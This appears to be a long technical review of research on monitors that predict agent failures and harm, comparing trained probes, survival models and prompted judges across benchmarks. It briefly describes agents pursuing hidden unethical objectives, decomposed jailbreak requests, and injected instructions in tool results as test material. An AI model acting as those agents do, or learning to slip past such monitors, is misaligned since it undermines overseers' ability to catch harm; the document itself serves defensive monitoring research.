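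This target needs more detailed labels than success or failure. Zhang and colleagues built AFTraj-2K, a dataset of about 2,300 runs, and obtained its labeled failures in two ways. They replaced one step of a successful run with a deliberate error, let the agents continue, and kept the run if it then failed. For runs that had failed on their own, they had language models propose the decisive step and kept it only if a majority of further checks confirmed it.

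They then trained Qwen2.5-7B in two stages. In the first stage, it learned from pairs of prefixes that differed by the decisive step. The correct answer was to continue before that step and to raise an alarm after it. The second stage used reinforcement learning, with a reward for each alarm that included the term

exp(−(predicted step − true step)² / 2σ²)

This term is 1 when the auditor predicts the exact step and shrinks as the prediction moves away from it. The auditor also earned credit for naming the responsible agent and lost a point for missing an error or flagging a safe prefix.

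On held-out runs, the trained auditor scored 66.4 on an F1 measure that requires identifying the exact step. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best prompted model, scored 46.6, and the untrained Qwen model scored 21.1. Most of the trained auditor's advantage over DeepSeek-V4-Pro came from fewer false alarms. It raised alarms on 2.4% of safe runs, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and found the exact step in 59.5% of failed runs, compared with 54.0%.

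A judge that gives a verdict after every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. With an independent 5.5% chance at each step, it would interrupt 43% of safe ten-step runs. The prompted models in this comparison gave only a verdict, so they had no threshold that could be raised to reduce false alarms. A judge that returned a probability, with a threshold set on past runs, might have come closer to the trained auditor's performance.

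The held-out runs also favour the trained auditor because they include deliberate errors generated by the same process as those in its training data. On Who&When, a separate benchmark, it identified the correct step 57.7% of the time, against 38.1% for GPT-4.1. These percentages match 15 correct steps in 26 runs and 16 in 42, which suggests that each model was scored only on the runs in which it raised an alarm. If so, the two models found about the same number of errors, but the trained auditor raised fewer alarms. Who&When contains only failed runs, so it can't show whether the trained auditor's low false-alarm rate holds on other data.

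### When failures become visible

Some failures give a monitor little evidence until the run can no longer be recovered. In *Failure as a Process*, human annotators checked a language model's draft annotations of 1,184 failed command-line runs. The median decisive error came at step 7, runs became unrecoverable around step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble appeared around step 16.

In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read partial transcripts and judged whether the run had already become unrecoverable. It was right in 82% of the cases it flagged, but it found only 18.2% of the unrecoverable runs when given just the name of the task. Adding the task's main requirements raised this to 28.8%, which is another reason to include the task with every prefix. It flagged at most 8.7% of failures before they became unrecoverable, so it mostly recognised failures that had already happened.

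*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tests a monitor that needs no recorded failures. It learns from healthy runs to predict measurements of the next step, such as text features and tool use, and raises an alarm when its prediction errors build up. Anything new may therefore trigger a false alarm. When Dubey moved a monitor calibrated on one agent model to another model doing the same tasks, it gave false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and had an AUROC of 0.527. Recalibrating it on the second model raised its AUROC to 0.885.

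A monitor's alarm threshold may not transfer to new data even when its ranking of runs does. Dubey's monitor had an AUROC of 0.745 on AFTraj-2K but caught only 4.8% of failures at a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms. One reason is that 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of the error, which left little time for evidence to build up.

Dubey also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted judge on 161 prompts. It detected 54.8% of failures, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. The judge caught every case in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which someone had corrupted the information given to the agent. The monitor caught all the corruption cases in the same dataset. Using both could therefore catch more failures than using either alone, at least for failures like these, most of which Dubey introduced deliberately.

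### Hidden-state probes

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states. *Doomed from the Start* trains a separate linear probe for each of an agent's first six rounds to predict whether the run will eventually fail. Each probe uses the hidden state at the last token of the agent's action. The experiments covered a crafting game and a shopping website, using three models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, with 800 runs for each combination of model and environment. No task appeared in both the training and test data.

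The probes could sometimes predict failure well after a single round. In the crafting game, the probe for Qwen-2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.86 at that point. On the shopping website, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B had an AUROC of 0.59 after one round and 0.90 after three, while Llama-3.2-3B's hidden states were of little use to the probe for the first two rounds.

The researchers used the probes to stop runs early, choosing thresholds intended to let 90% of eventually successful runs finish. This saved 25–60% of the tokens the agents would have generated. At a stricter 95% target, probes saved 41.6% of the tokens for Qwen3-1.7B on the shopping website, compared with 9.9% for a monitor based on observable behaviour. But that monitor used only five simple measurements, such as the number of tokens and of earlier error messages, so the result doesn't show that hidden states are better than embeddings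 of the transcript's text.

*Doomed from the Start* also shows how much data it takes to guarantee that a system will rarely stop runs that would have succeeded. Even if the system lets all n successful runs in a fresh sample finish, the 95% lower confidence bound on the true share it lets finish is only 0.05^(1/n), so a claim of 99% requires at least 299 successful runs. By the same formula, if a harm monitor caught all ten known harms in a fresh sample, the developer could claim with 95% confidence only that it catches at least 74% of such cases.

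*Goal-Drift Probes* reports an even stronger signal, with linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B predicting failure three steps ahead at an AUROC of 0.989 on ALFWorld, a text-based set of household tasks. On two newly collected sets of runs, AUROC fell to between 0.88 and 0.91. To check that the probe wasn't just detecting late steps, the researchers removed all linear information about the step number from the hidden states, and AUROC stayed at 0.939 or higher. The step number alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result, although this correction can leave nonlinear information behind. Another probe identified the agent's task with a balanced accuracy of 83.4%, so the failure probe may also have used differences in difficulty between tasks.

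### EarlyEval and the use of past attempts

Using task difficulty as a predictor is sometimes reasonable. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) wanted to make benchmarks cheaper by stopping a run once its result was clear. In one of their examples, an agent fixed a bug with a one-line change at step 23, then spent another 22 steps testing. Stopping at step 23 would have recorded the same result at about half the cost.

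EarlyEval trains two sets of decision trees, one to recognise success and the other failure. Their inputs include counts of actions and errors, TF-IDF features of the text, and, where available, overlap with the reference solution. If either set's score passes its threshold, the run stops and the prediction becomes the result. Shi and colleagues tested the trees on each agent after training them on other agents' attempts at the same benchmark.

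On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs, the system stopped about 35% of runs with 95% accuracy and saved 26% of all steps. Agents' measured success rates changed by only 1.1 percentage points on average. The system can legitimately use past attempts at the benchmark's tasks as evidence, because the benchmark won't change and the goal is an accurate overall success rate. A monitor that interrupts an agent in use must instead detect whether the current attempt is going wrong.

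### The task-difficulty objection

The experiments by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suggest that most early monitors can't be used to answer that question. In their example of two coding tasks, an agent fails the easy task in one of ten attempts and the hard task in nine of ten, and a predictor gives every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. The predictor's AUROC is high because, in 81 of the 100 possible pairs of a failed and a successful run, the failed run is from the hard task and the successful run is from the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly.

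AUROC compares every failed run with every successful run. There are ten of each, which makes 100 pairs:

| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | Correct order |
| Easy task | Easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tie |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tie |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | Wrong order |

A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. If we count only the 18 pairs from the same task, all are ties and the AUROC is 0.50. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues call this figure the *within-task AUROC*, and they also hold the agent's model fixed.

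The usual, pooled AUROC is a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × AUROC for all other pairs

The weight w is the share of pairs that come from the same task and model. It is 18% in the example but falls quickly as the number of tasks grows. With 500 tasks and ten attempts at each, the researchers found a w of 0.068%. Raising the within-task AUROC from 0.5 to 1 would then increase the pooled AUROC by 0.0003 if nothing else changed. Pooled AUROC is therefore almost useless for judging whether a monitor can distinguish attempts at the same task.

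The benchmark experiments tested several predictors of agent failure on two large collections of coding runs. The first contains about 80,000 runs by three Llama models using the SWE-agent system. The second, SWE-rebench, contains about 67,000 runs by a larger Qwen model.

| Predictor | Runs | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of other attempts, no transcript | SWE-agent | 0.945 | 0.500 |
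| Transcript features after 5 turns | SWE-agent | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Transcript features after 20 turns | SWE-agent | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| EarlyEval before the first action | SWE-rebench | Up to 0.72 | 0.500 |
| EarlyEval at the end of the run | SWE-rebench | Up to 0.77 | Below 0.58 |

After one step on SWE-rebench, versions of EarlyEval had within-task AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.52. Probes trained on the hidden states of two open models did no better early in a run, with average within-task AUROCs of 0.509 and 0.513. Each model had attempted 500 coding tasks ten times, and for one of them the researchers had enough data to rule out an early AUROC of about 0.55 or more. In some tests, the hidden states identified the code repository almost perfectly, which fits the idea that probes learn about the task more easily than about the attempt.

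These results cast doubt on the AUROC of 0.86 in *Doomed from the Start* as evidence about individual runs. That figure pools different tasks, so it may partly reflect how hard each kind of task is. The paper also tested much weaker agents. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that, across 17 models in another dataset, failures within a task were generally harder to predict for more capable agents. The within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model but only 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. If this pattern holds, a monitor tested on an old agent may become less useful after an upgrade, even on the same benchmark tasks.

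The objection clearly applies to PrefixGuard, whose training data included attempts at every test task. TerminalBench has only 89 tasks and more than 34,000 runs, so the monitor could easily learn how often each task fails. This would help most with the infinite horizon, where the label is whether the run fails. With a three-step horizon, the monitor also has to distinguish late steps from early ones, which it can't do from task difficulty alone.

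Task difficulty is less likely to inflate AgentForesight's results. The two examples in each training pair come from the same run and differ by one step, so a monitor can't use the task to tell them apart. The main score requires the monitor to identify the exact step of the error, which it can't infer from the task's difficulty. The good results could still depend on recognising artificial errors, but they are better evidence than a pooled AUROC that the monitor uses information from the run itself.

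The SWE-agent runs do contain some signal. Within-task AUROC rose with prefix length, and it also rose when the researchers followed the same runs from turn 1 to turn 10. The evidence supports a weak early signal that strengthens later, at least for weaker agents.

### How accurate a monitor must be to stop runs

Stopping a run early saves tokens but may end a run that would have succeeded. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured this trade-off by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counting how many tasks the agent solved. They first used the budget on tasks that seemed likely to succeed. With 2 million tokens, one model solved 162 tasks this way, compared with 53 when it took the tasks in turn.

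The next experiment tested whether stopping runs could improve on such a policy, using the other open model. Adding a real monitor after five turns lowered the result by an estimated 0.6 to 4.2 tasks, depending on the budget, but every 95% interval included zero. In simulations of monitors with different levels of accuracy, stopping runs began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. The real early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

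These thresholds depend on the tasks and the budget. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor did not help with budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens, though it did with 25 million. The thresholds also rest on the assumption that an alarm always ends the attempt. Dubey instead returned flagged runs to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and let it continue from there. This fixed 45% of failures, compared with 16% for simply trying again, and raised the success rate from 52% to 73%. The alarms came from exact checks, such as recalculating a total from the tool results, so the method works only where software can verify part of the answer.

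### Using differences between tasks

Differences in risk between tasks are still useful for deciding what to review. In the two-task example, a reviewer with time for ten runs could review every attempt at the hard task and find nine of the ten failures, whereas they would find five on average by choosing runs at random. The same applies to harm. Deleting old backups is riskier than summarising a meeting, and a model that ranks transcripts accordingly is useful even if it can't distinguish a careful deletion from a careless one.

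However, a developer may not need a text encoder for this. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared three predictors on about 6,700 runs of assistant tasks. The failure rate of the same model's other attempts at the same task gave a pooled AUROC of 0.894, features of the transcript gave 0.726, and the two together gave 0.923. Adding the transcript features to the failure rate left the Brier score at 0.103, so they improved the ranking slightly but not the overall accuracy of the probabilities. A table of past failure rates for each type of task is therefore a hard baseline to beat.

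Text is more useful for tasks that nobody has tried before, because there are no past failure rates to look up, but the evidence on how well it predicts failure on them is mixed. A predictor that used the problem description and the repository's name had an AUROC of about 0.6 on new coding tasks in both large collections. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also cite a model by Ge and colleagues that used several features of each task and reached 0.841 on new tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

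Knowing that a task is risky doesn't help decide when to interrupt a particular attempt. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 would stop all ten attempts at the hard task, including the one that would have succeeded, and would miss the single failure on the easy task. It would stop the hard-task attempts before the first step, since the risk never changes during the run.

Stopping a run may still be the right decision when the potential harm is serious. The replay experiments counted only solved tasks and tokens, but an incident can do far more damage than abandoning a run. If the harm would be 1,000 times as large as the loss from abandoning the run, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 0.1%, provided that stopping prevents it. A developer could then refuse the riskiest kinds of task, or require a person to approve them, without using any evidence from the individual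 run. This requires an accurate probability of harm for each kind of task, which none of these failure benchmarks can provide.

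## Comparisons of trained models and prompted judges in detecting or anticipating harm

Benchmarks of task failure provide little evidence about harm, but several studies examine it more directly. Some test whether a model can recognise harm that is already visible in a text, and others test whether it can anticipate harm from steps that still look innocent, which is much harder. If a transcript shows an agent emailing a password to a stranger, the monitor only has to recognise the problem. In the backup example, it would have to infer from a routine deletion that somebody will later need the files.

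Small trained models detect visible harm fairly well and cost a tiny fraction of what a large language model costs to run. The evidence on anticipating harm is mixed, and none of these studies checked its predictions against harm that happened after a run.

### Recognising harm that is already visible

In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuned encoders with larger safety judges. They sent harmful and harmless prompts to 16 language models, often disguising the harmful requests, and collected 563,216 question-answer pairs. Seven judges classified each answer as harmful or not. The researchers then trained two Ettin encoders, with 150 million and 400 million parameters, on the majority label.

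The researchers then tested the encoders and judges on 42,899 new pairs from two other benchmarks. Recall is the share of harmful cases that a judge flagged.

| Judge | Type | F1 | Recall | Share of pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.767 | 79.2% | 5.1% |
| SorryBench | Prompted GPT-4o-mini | 0.706 | 88.8% | 7.3% |
| JailbreakBench | Prompted Llama 3.3 70B | 0.615 | 50.7% | 3.1% |
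| Ettin-150M | Fine-tuned encoder | 0.547 | 57.8% | 4.8% |
| Ettin-400M | Fine-tuned encoder | 0.449 | 85.4% | 13.4% |
| LlamaGuard 4 | Fine-tuned language model | 0.385 | 34.2% | 3.5% |
| Claude judge | Prompted Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.319 | 99.4% | 25.1% |
| StrongReject | Prompted Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.289 | 90.0% | 25.1% |

Both encoders beat several much larger models but not the three best prompted judges. Much of the ranking depends on how readily each judge flags an answer. The table's figures imply that about 4.8% of the test pairs were labelled harmful. The Claude judge found nearly all of them but flagged about five times as many pairs as were labelled harmful. The two encoders also had almost equal AUROCs (0.939 and 0.929), so the larger one has a lower F1 mainly because its threshold flags more pairs.

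The judges also disagreed about what counts as harmful. Fleiss' kappa on the training data was 0.232, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The Claude judge and StrongReject both use Claude Haiku 4.5, but their agreement was barely above chance (0.033), so the differences in prompt and scoring rules were evidently enough to produce very different judgments.

The encoders learned from these votes, so they in effect approximate the judges' majority decision with less compute. A majority vote can cancel out some of the individual judges' biases, which may explain why the encoders beat some of the judges whose votes they learned from. However, their training data included no information about what anyone did with the answers.

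The test labels are also questionable. Jeon and colleagues took them from the original benchmarks, where they describe the prompts and not the new responses, so a judge that correctly classifies a refusal as safe could be marked wrong. Two of the three best judges also follow the scoring rules of the benchmarks that supplied the test prompts, which may have raised their scores.

When Jeon and colleagues kept only the test cases on which the judges largely agreed, both encoders' F1 scores rose to at least 0.80. They attribute the improvement to cleaner labels, but this filter also removes ambiguous cases, which are harder to classify even with perfect labels.

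One of Jeon and colleagues' attack techniques resembles the way harm can build up in an agent's run. It splits a harmful request into harmless-looking questions and then asks the model to combine the answers. The smaller encoder missed 50.6% of the harmful responses produced this way. They attribute this to the encoder's input, which contained only the final question and answer. But the larger encoder had the same input and missed 11.6%, its lowest rate for any technique. The final answer must therefore often have contained enough evidence to detect the harm, but when harm is delayed, it may contain none.

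### Training on 300 examples

A much smaller training set can correct a specific weakness. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) pairs each harmful request with four harmful responses and eight harmless ones, which include refusals, irrelevant answers and empty promises such as "Sure, here is a guide" with no guide. A judge gets full marks for a request only if it scores every harmful response above every harmless one, and half marks if it scores them all above only the refusals and other safe responses.

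The best existing prompt for GPT-4o scored 0.750 out of 1. Yang and colleagues wrote a more precise prompt, which raised the score to 0.786. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller language model, on 300 examples with a similar prompt, and it scored 0.896.

Nearly all of the fine-tuned model's gain over the prompted one came from empty promises, where it scored 0.967 against 0.679, and, to a lesser extent, irrelevant answers. The prompted model was slightly better at telling harmful responses from refusals. A separate test, which did not include a prompted judge, compared models with human labels. The fine-tuned model agreed with those labels 82.9% of the time, about the same as an existing trained classifier (82.5%).

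People provided only 100 of the 300 training labels. The other 200 came from ROUGE, which measures how many words a response shares with a reference answer. This worked because the researchers had an example of a harmful answer to each request. A developer has no such reference for an agent's transcript, since the same deletion can be harmless in one company and disastrous in another. The result suggests that a few hundred labels can teach a language model a clearer definition of harm, but it doesn't show that they can teach it which actions cause damage later.

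### Cost and speed

Encoders are clearly cheaper to run. On the same machine, Ettin-150M processed 244.8 conversations per second and LlamaGuard 4 processed 1.31. The machine cost $22.03 an hour, so a million conversations would cost about $25 with the encoder and $4,700 with LlamaGuard 4. The median delay was 3.6 milliseconds for the encoder and 718 for LlamaGuard 4.

LlamaGuard 4 is itself a fine-tuned classifier with 12 billion parameters, so these figures don't show what it costs to call a commercial model. Agent transcripts may also be much longer than the 100 conversations in the test. Even so, a developer could afford to run an encoder after every step of every run, but may not be able to afford running a large judge that often.

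### Anticipating harm from innocent steps

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) directly tests whether a monitor can anticipate unethical actions. It contains 1,000 written sequences of actions, half of which lead to something unethical. In one example, an agent handling university admissions publishes the criteria, adjusts the weights in the scoring rubric and discusses how well applicants fit with the faculty. Each step is defensible, but together they prepare the agent to favour applicants with ties to particular professors. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one.

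Gemma3-27B, prompted without training on the task, had an F1 of 0.839, compared with 0.774 for a linear probe trained on the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B. Human annotators scored 0.907, although the researchers had excluded those who scored below 0.3. Because half of the sequences are unethical, a monitor that always predicts an unethical ending would score 0.667.

This is limited evidence that a prompted judge can outperform a trained probe, because the two used different language models and the gap may reflect the models more than the methods. GPT-5-mini wrote the sequences, and the labels record whether it had been given a hidden unethical objective. A monitor could therefore do well by recognising how GPT-5-mini writes a secret plan, whereas the backup agent had no such plan.

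Qwen3Guard, a family of models trained to recognise explicit harm, scored between 0.175 and 0.261, far below the score for always predicting the worst. This training evidently doesn't ensure that a model can anticipate harm. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the F1 of most of the Qwen3 models tested, including a drop of 0.208 for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

### SafetyDrift's Markov chain

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) reports a much larger advantage for a trained model. Its monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules convert these into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated".

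Suppose an agent reads customer records, saves a summary to a file and emails it to someone. Reading sensitive data raises the level to "mild", and saving the file doesn't change it. Sending the email uses the network and can't be undone, so the level becomes "violated".

The monitor is a *Markov chain*, a model in which the next level depends only on the current one. Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated the chances of moving between levels from 285 runs by agents based on Claude Sonnet. At the "mild" level, the agent had a 13% chance of a violation at the next step, a 74% chance of staying at "mild" and a 13% chance of moving to "elevated", where the chance of a violation was 7% per step. The risk within two steps is therefore

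0.13 + (0.74 × 0.13) + (0.13 × 0.07) ≈ 23.5%

It was 46.3% within five steps. This is a discrete-time survival model with one hazard for each risk level and no text embedding. The monitor uses separate probabilities for four task categories and raises an alarm when the risk over the next few steps passes a threshold.

On 72 test runs, the trained model detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and gave false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs. A prompted judge, Claude Haiku, detected 52.6% of violations and gave false alarms on 38.2% of safe runs. Giving the judge the three most recent actions raised its detection rate to 57.9% and its false alarm rate to 47.1%.

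The chain has no state for the competing event of finishing a task, so it implies that every agent will eventually commit a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori explain that this implication applies only to agents that run indefinitely without supervision. In their data, 171 of 357 runs ended without a violation.

### How much the task category explains

The category of the task almost decides whether a run will contain a violation:

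| Category | Runs | Violations | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | 86 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | 65 |
| Total | 357 | 186 | 171 |

Consider a rule that flags every communication and data-handling run before it starts and ignores the rest. Dhodapkar and Pishori did not test such a rule, but its performance can be calculated from their counts:

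- Violations caught: (100 + 80)/186 = 180/186, or 96.8%
- Safe runs flagged: (0 + 20)/171 = 20/171, or 11.7%

The match is even closer on the test set, which contains a fifth of the runs, with each category and outcome in the same proportion as in the full dataset. It should therefore contain 20 communication runs, all with violations, and 20 data-handling runs, 16 of them with violations. The rule would catch 36 of the 38 violations (94.7%) and flag 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%), exactly the monitor's results.

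The timing of the monitor's alarms may still have depended on the agent's actions. But the published totals give no evidence that the monitor could distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones within a category. Many predictors of task failure have the same problem. Only the data handling category has enough runs of both kinds to test this properly.

The comparison with the judge is also uneven. The researchers asked Claude Haiku whether the current action was a violation, while the monitor estimated whether one was coming. The judge received one action, or at most a few recent ones, and its prompt did not include the violation rates for each category. PrefixGuard's prompted judge also had no information about how often agents failed.

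A more basic problem is that the same rules define both the monitor's risk levels and what counts as a violation. These rules depend on which tool an agent used and how sensitive its data were, but not on what it wrote. If an agent reads customer records and then sends an email with all the personal details removed, that still counts as a violation, and a judge that reads the email and correctly calls it safe is marked wrong. The high detection rate therefore measures how well the monitor predicts violations of its own rules, which may differ a great deal from how well it predicts harm.

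Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor may be only about seven times faster than the judge, although they describe it as more than 60,000 times faster. Its fixed rules could classify only 85% of steps, and a language model handled the other 15%. The judge took 588 milliseconds per step. If each of the language model calls takes as long, the monitor averages about 88 milliseconds per step.

### Acting on a forecast

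*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also uses a Markov chain, but an expert chooses the yes/no facts that define its states. For a household robot, these facts might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. The monitor intervenes when the estimated chance of staying safe falls below a threshold.

In simulated household tasks, an agent based on GPT-4o-mini behaved unsafely in 40.6% of runs and completed 59.4% of tasks. With the threshold at 0.9, stopping the agent after each alarm reduced unsafe runs to 2.6%, but it also reduced task completion to 10.4%. Warning the agent and letting it choose again reduced unsafe runs to 14.1% and lowered completion only to 47.7%. A moderately accurate forecast may therefore be more useful for prompting the agent to reconsider than for ending a run.

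The thresholds were harder to set in simulated driving, where ProbGuard monitored a conventional driving system with no language model. At a threshold of 0.3, it flagged no safe drives. At 0.5 it flagged 75% of them, and at 0.7 it flagged all of them. The 0.7 threshold also gave the longest average warning, 38.7 seconds before a collision.

ProbGuard learned each household model from only 30 runs. To avoid treating unseen events as impossible, Wang and colleagues added one imaginary transition for every move that the domain's rules allow. If an agent leaves a state 30 times, never for the unsafe state, and three moves are possible, the estimated chance of the unsafe move is 1/(30 + 3), or about 3%. Adding these transitions is a reasonable precaution for a stove, but if the true risk were one in 1,000, the estimate would be about 30 times too high.

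The study did not compare ProbGuard with a prompted judge. ProbGuard needs an expert to identify which facts matter, which is the hardest part of anticipating an unfamiliar kind of harm.

### The case for reasoning about consequences

A model trained on past harms has little relevant data when an agent does something with no precedent. A language model can instead combine general facts to make a new prediction. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sets up a lighting tool for a video game and is later asked to train a neural network. The agent plans to install a newer graphics driver for the training, but that driver would stop the lighting tool from working. The agent's earlier steps and some knowledge of the software are enough to foresee this conflict.

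This is the best argument for a prompted judge, but *JANUS* tests a trained version of the idea. Xiong and colleagues trained its model, Vanguard, from Qwen3-8B. They simulated agent runs, including the results of every tool call, and cut them into 75,180 prefixes. GPT-5.5 labelled each prefix safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe and summarised what happened next in the simulation.

Vanguard works in two stages. It first writes a short forecast of the agent's next actions, then uses the forecast and the transcript to choose a label. During training, each forecast earned a reward made up of two equal parts:

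reward = 0.5 × similarity to the real continuation + 0.5 × usefulness for choosing the label

The second part was the average reward from eight attempts to label the prefix using that forecast. A forecast scores low on the first part if it is vague, and low on the second if it omits the dangerous step, even if it is otherwise accurate.

The table shows how often an attack succeeded or an agent otherwise acted unsafely. AgentDojo plants malicious instructions in tool results, Agent-SafetyBench covers many kinds of risky tool use, AgentLAB contains attacks spread over several turns, and LPS-Bench tests plans whose dangers emerge later.

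| Benchmark | No guard | Qwen3-8B without this training | Best other guard | Vanguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 16.6% | 6.6% | 6.2% | 5.4% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 29.3% | 12.8% | 10.2% | 6.8% |
| AgentLAB | 28.8% | 12.3% | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| LPS-Bench | 84.2% | 32.3% | 33.2% | 7.5% |

The comparison with untrained Qwen3-8B is the most useful because both guards are built on the same language model. Training cut the average rate from 16.0% to 7.1%, and the improvement was by far the largest on LPS-Bench. None of the other guards was a large, current model with a carefully written prompt, so the results don't show that training would beat the best available judge. Xiong and colleagues also trained each version only once.

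The size of the LPS-Bench gain is hard to interpret because a guard that blocked every action would score 0% there, and the study measured the effect on harmless tasks only in AgentDojo. Agents completed 68.0% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks both with Vanguard and with no guard, but harmless long-term plans may look more suspicious than those tasks do.

Foresight also weakened when less of the run was available. With only the first quarter of each run, the unsafe rate on LPS-Bench was 49.8%, worse than Qwen3Guard's 33.2%. Vanguard had the lowest rate once half of the run was available.

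### SafePred's results

SafePred is closer to plain prompting, since its main version uses Qwen3-Max without further training to predict the consequences of each proposed action. In one case Chen and colleagues describe, a command asked for administrator rights and the agent was about to type the placeholder "password". SafePred predicted that the password could later be exposed in logs or scripts, and the agent waited for a person to enter it.

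With SafePred, the agent complied with the safety policies in 99.0% of OS-Harm tasks and 97.6% of WASP tasks. With the best competing guard, it complied in 95.0% and 92.9%. SafePred also raised the agent's success rate from 22.0% to 35.0% on OS-Harm and from 63.1% to 97.6% on WASP. These gains came from the whole system, which also explains the predicted problem and helps the agent revise its plan, so they don't measure the accuracy of the forecasts alone. When the researchers had several guards label each action in recorded WASP runs, SafePred labeled 90.6% correctly, compared with 89.4% and 89.5% for two guards that don't forecast.

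The evidence on long-term risk is weaker. SafePred and the generic safety prompt both complied with the policies on all 44 relevant tasks, but the undefended agent had broken them only three times. The paper gives SafePred's success rate on these tasks as 35.0%, which no whole number of successes out of 44 can produce. SafePred's rate across all OS-Harm tasks is also 35.0%, so the researchers may have copied that figure by mistake. Their estimate of how much long-term prediction contributed to success is therefore doubtful too, because they compared the reduced versions of SafePred with the same figure.

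SafePred-8B, the smaller trained version, complied in 94.0% of OS-Harm tasks. Its training examples also came from OS-Harm, so this score may not carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

Anticipating harm also takes more computation and time. SafePred increased the average number of tokens per task from about 133,000 to 248,000, and tasks took about three times as long.

Both studies make a good case that language models can identify plausible consequences that a list of past incidents would miss, but neither shows how often those consequences occur. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks contain few delayed or cumulative harms. A judge that correctly explains how a driver update could break another program may still assign a 60% risk to a failure that happens once in 500 updates. Survprompt had the same problem in medicine, where it could estimate typical survival times but its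 survival curves failed calibration tests.

### Giving a judge's assessment to a survival head

A developer doesn't have to choose between the two approaches. The judge can supply general knowledge, and a survival head can learn from outcomes how much weight to give it. The simple correction described earlier used only the judge's score. A fuller version adds an embedding:

hₖ = sigmoid(bₖ + w·s + v·z)

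The monthly baseline, bₖ, and the judge's score, s, work as before. The embedding, z, can represent the transcript or the judge's written explanation, and v contains the embedding's weights. With 12 months and an embedding compressed to 16 numbers, the head has 29 weights (12 baselines, one for the score and 16 for the embedding).

Suppose the baseline for a month is −7, w is 0.5 and the embedding contributes nothing. A judge's score of 80% has log-odds of 1.39, which gives a hazard of about 0.18%. A score of 20% gives about 0.05%. The model puts both risks far below the judge's scores to match the observed rate of harm. If the judge consistently overestimates the danger of certain actions, the embedding can lower their predicted risk further, given enough outcomes to learn from.

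The judge's explanation could supply the judgement that an agent's transcript lacks. For the backup run, a good judge might write that the agent broke a 60-day retention rule and that nobody would find out until someone needed an old file. This would give a cause and a clue about timing, which the agent's final report omits.

The *JANUS* experiments offer some indirect support. When Xiong and colleagues removed the written forecast from the trained model's input, the average unsafe rate on three benchmarks rose from 7.2% to 12.3%, and agents completed fewer harmless tasks in AgentDojo. Replacing the forecast with a summary of what actually happened lowered the unsafe rate only to 5.2%. The written forecasts therefore seem to have been useful and fairly close to the best possible. However, the model had learned to rely on a forecast, so it may have done worse without one partly because the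 input was unfamiliar. A model trained without forecasts did slightly worse still, with an unsafe rate of 14.9%.

A developer could also replace the judge's overall score with answers to separate questions, such as whether anyone can undo the action, who would notice the damage and how soon it could appear. The head can then learn a weight for each answer. SafetyDrift similarly uses a language model to classify the steps that its rules don't cover.

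These designs need the same judge and prompt throughout. If a provider updates the judge, a score of 80% may no longer mean what it meant in the training data, so the developer has to rescore the old transcripts. As with rewritten transcripts, the judge must also assess each prefix separately so that later turns don't affect earlier scores.

### Using an encoder as a first filter

When running a judge on every transcript is too expensive, an encoder can first filter which transcripts go to the judge. Jeon and colleagues recommend this approach, and Anthropic used a similar first pass in its search for security incidents.

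The test results for Ettin-400M and the AILuminate judge show the trade-off in using an encoder to filter pairs before judging them. Among 100,000 question-answer pairs, about 4,800 would be harmful. The encoder would flag about 13,400 pairs, including 4,100 of the harmful ones. If the two models make independent errors, the judge would then recognise about 3,250 of those, or 68% of all the harmful pairs. Running the judge on every pair would find about 3,800, or 79%. Filtering therefore cuts the judge's workload by 87% but misses about 550 harmful pairs that the judge would have found. A lower encoder threshold would recover some of them but send more pairs to the judge.

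The loss could be far greater for delayed harm. An encoder trained to recognise harmful-looking text would probably discard the backup run, so the judge would never assess the missing files. The developer could train the filter on the verdicts of a judge that forecasts consequences, much as Chen and colleagues trained SafePred-8B. The developer should also send the judge a random sample of rejected transcripts to limit the bias from selective auditing.

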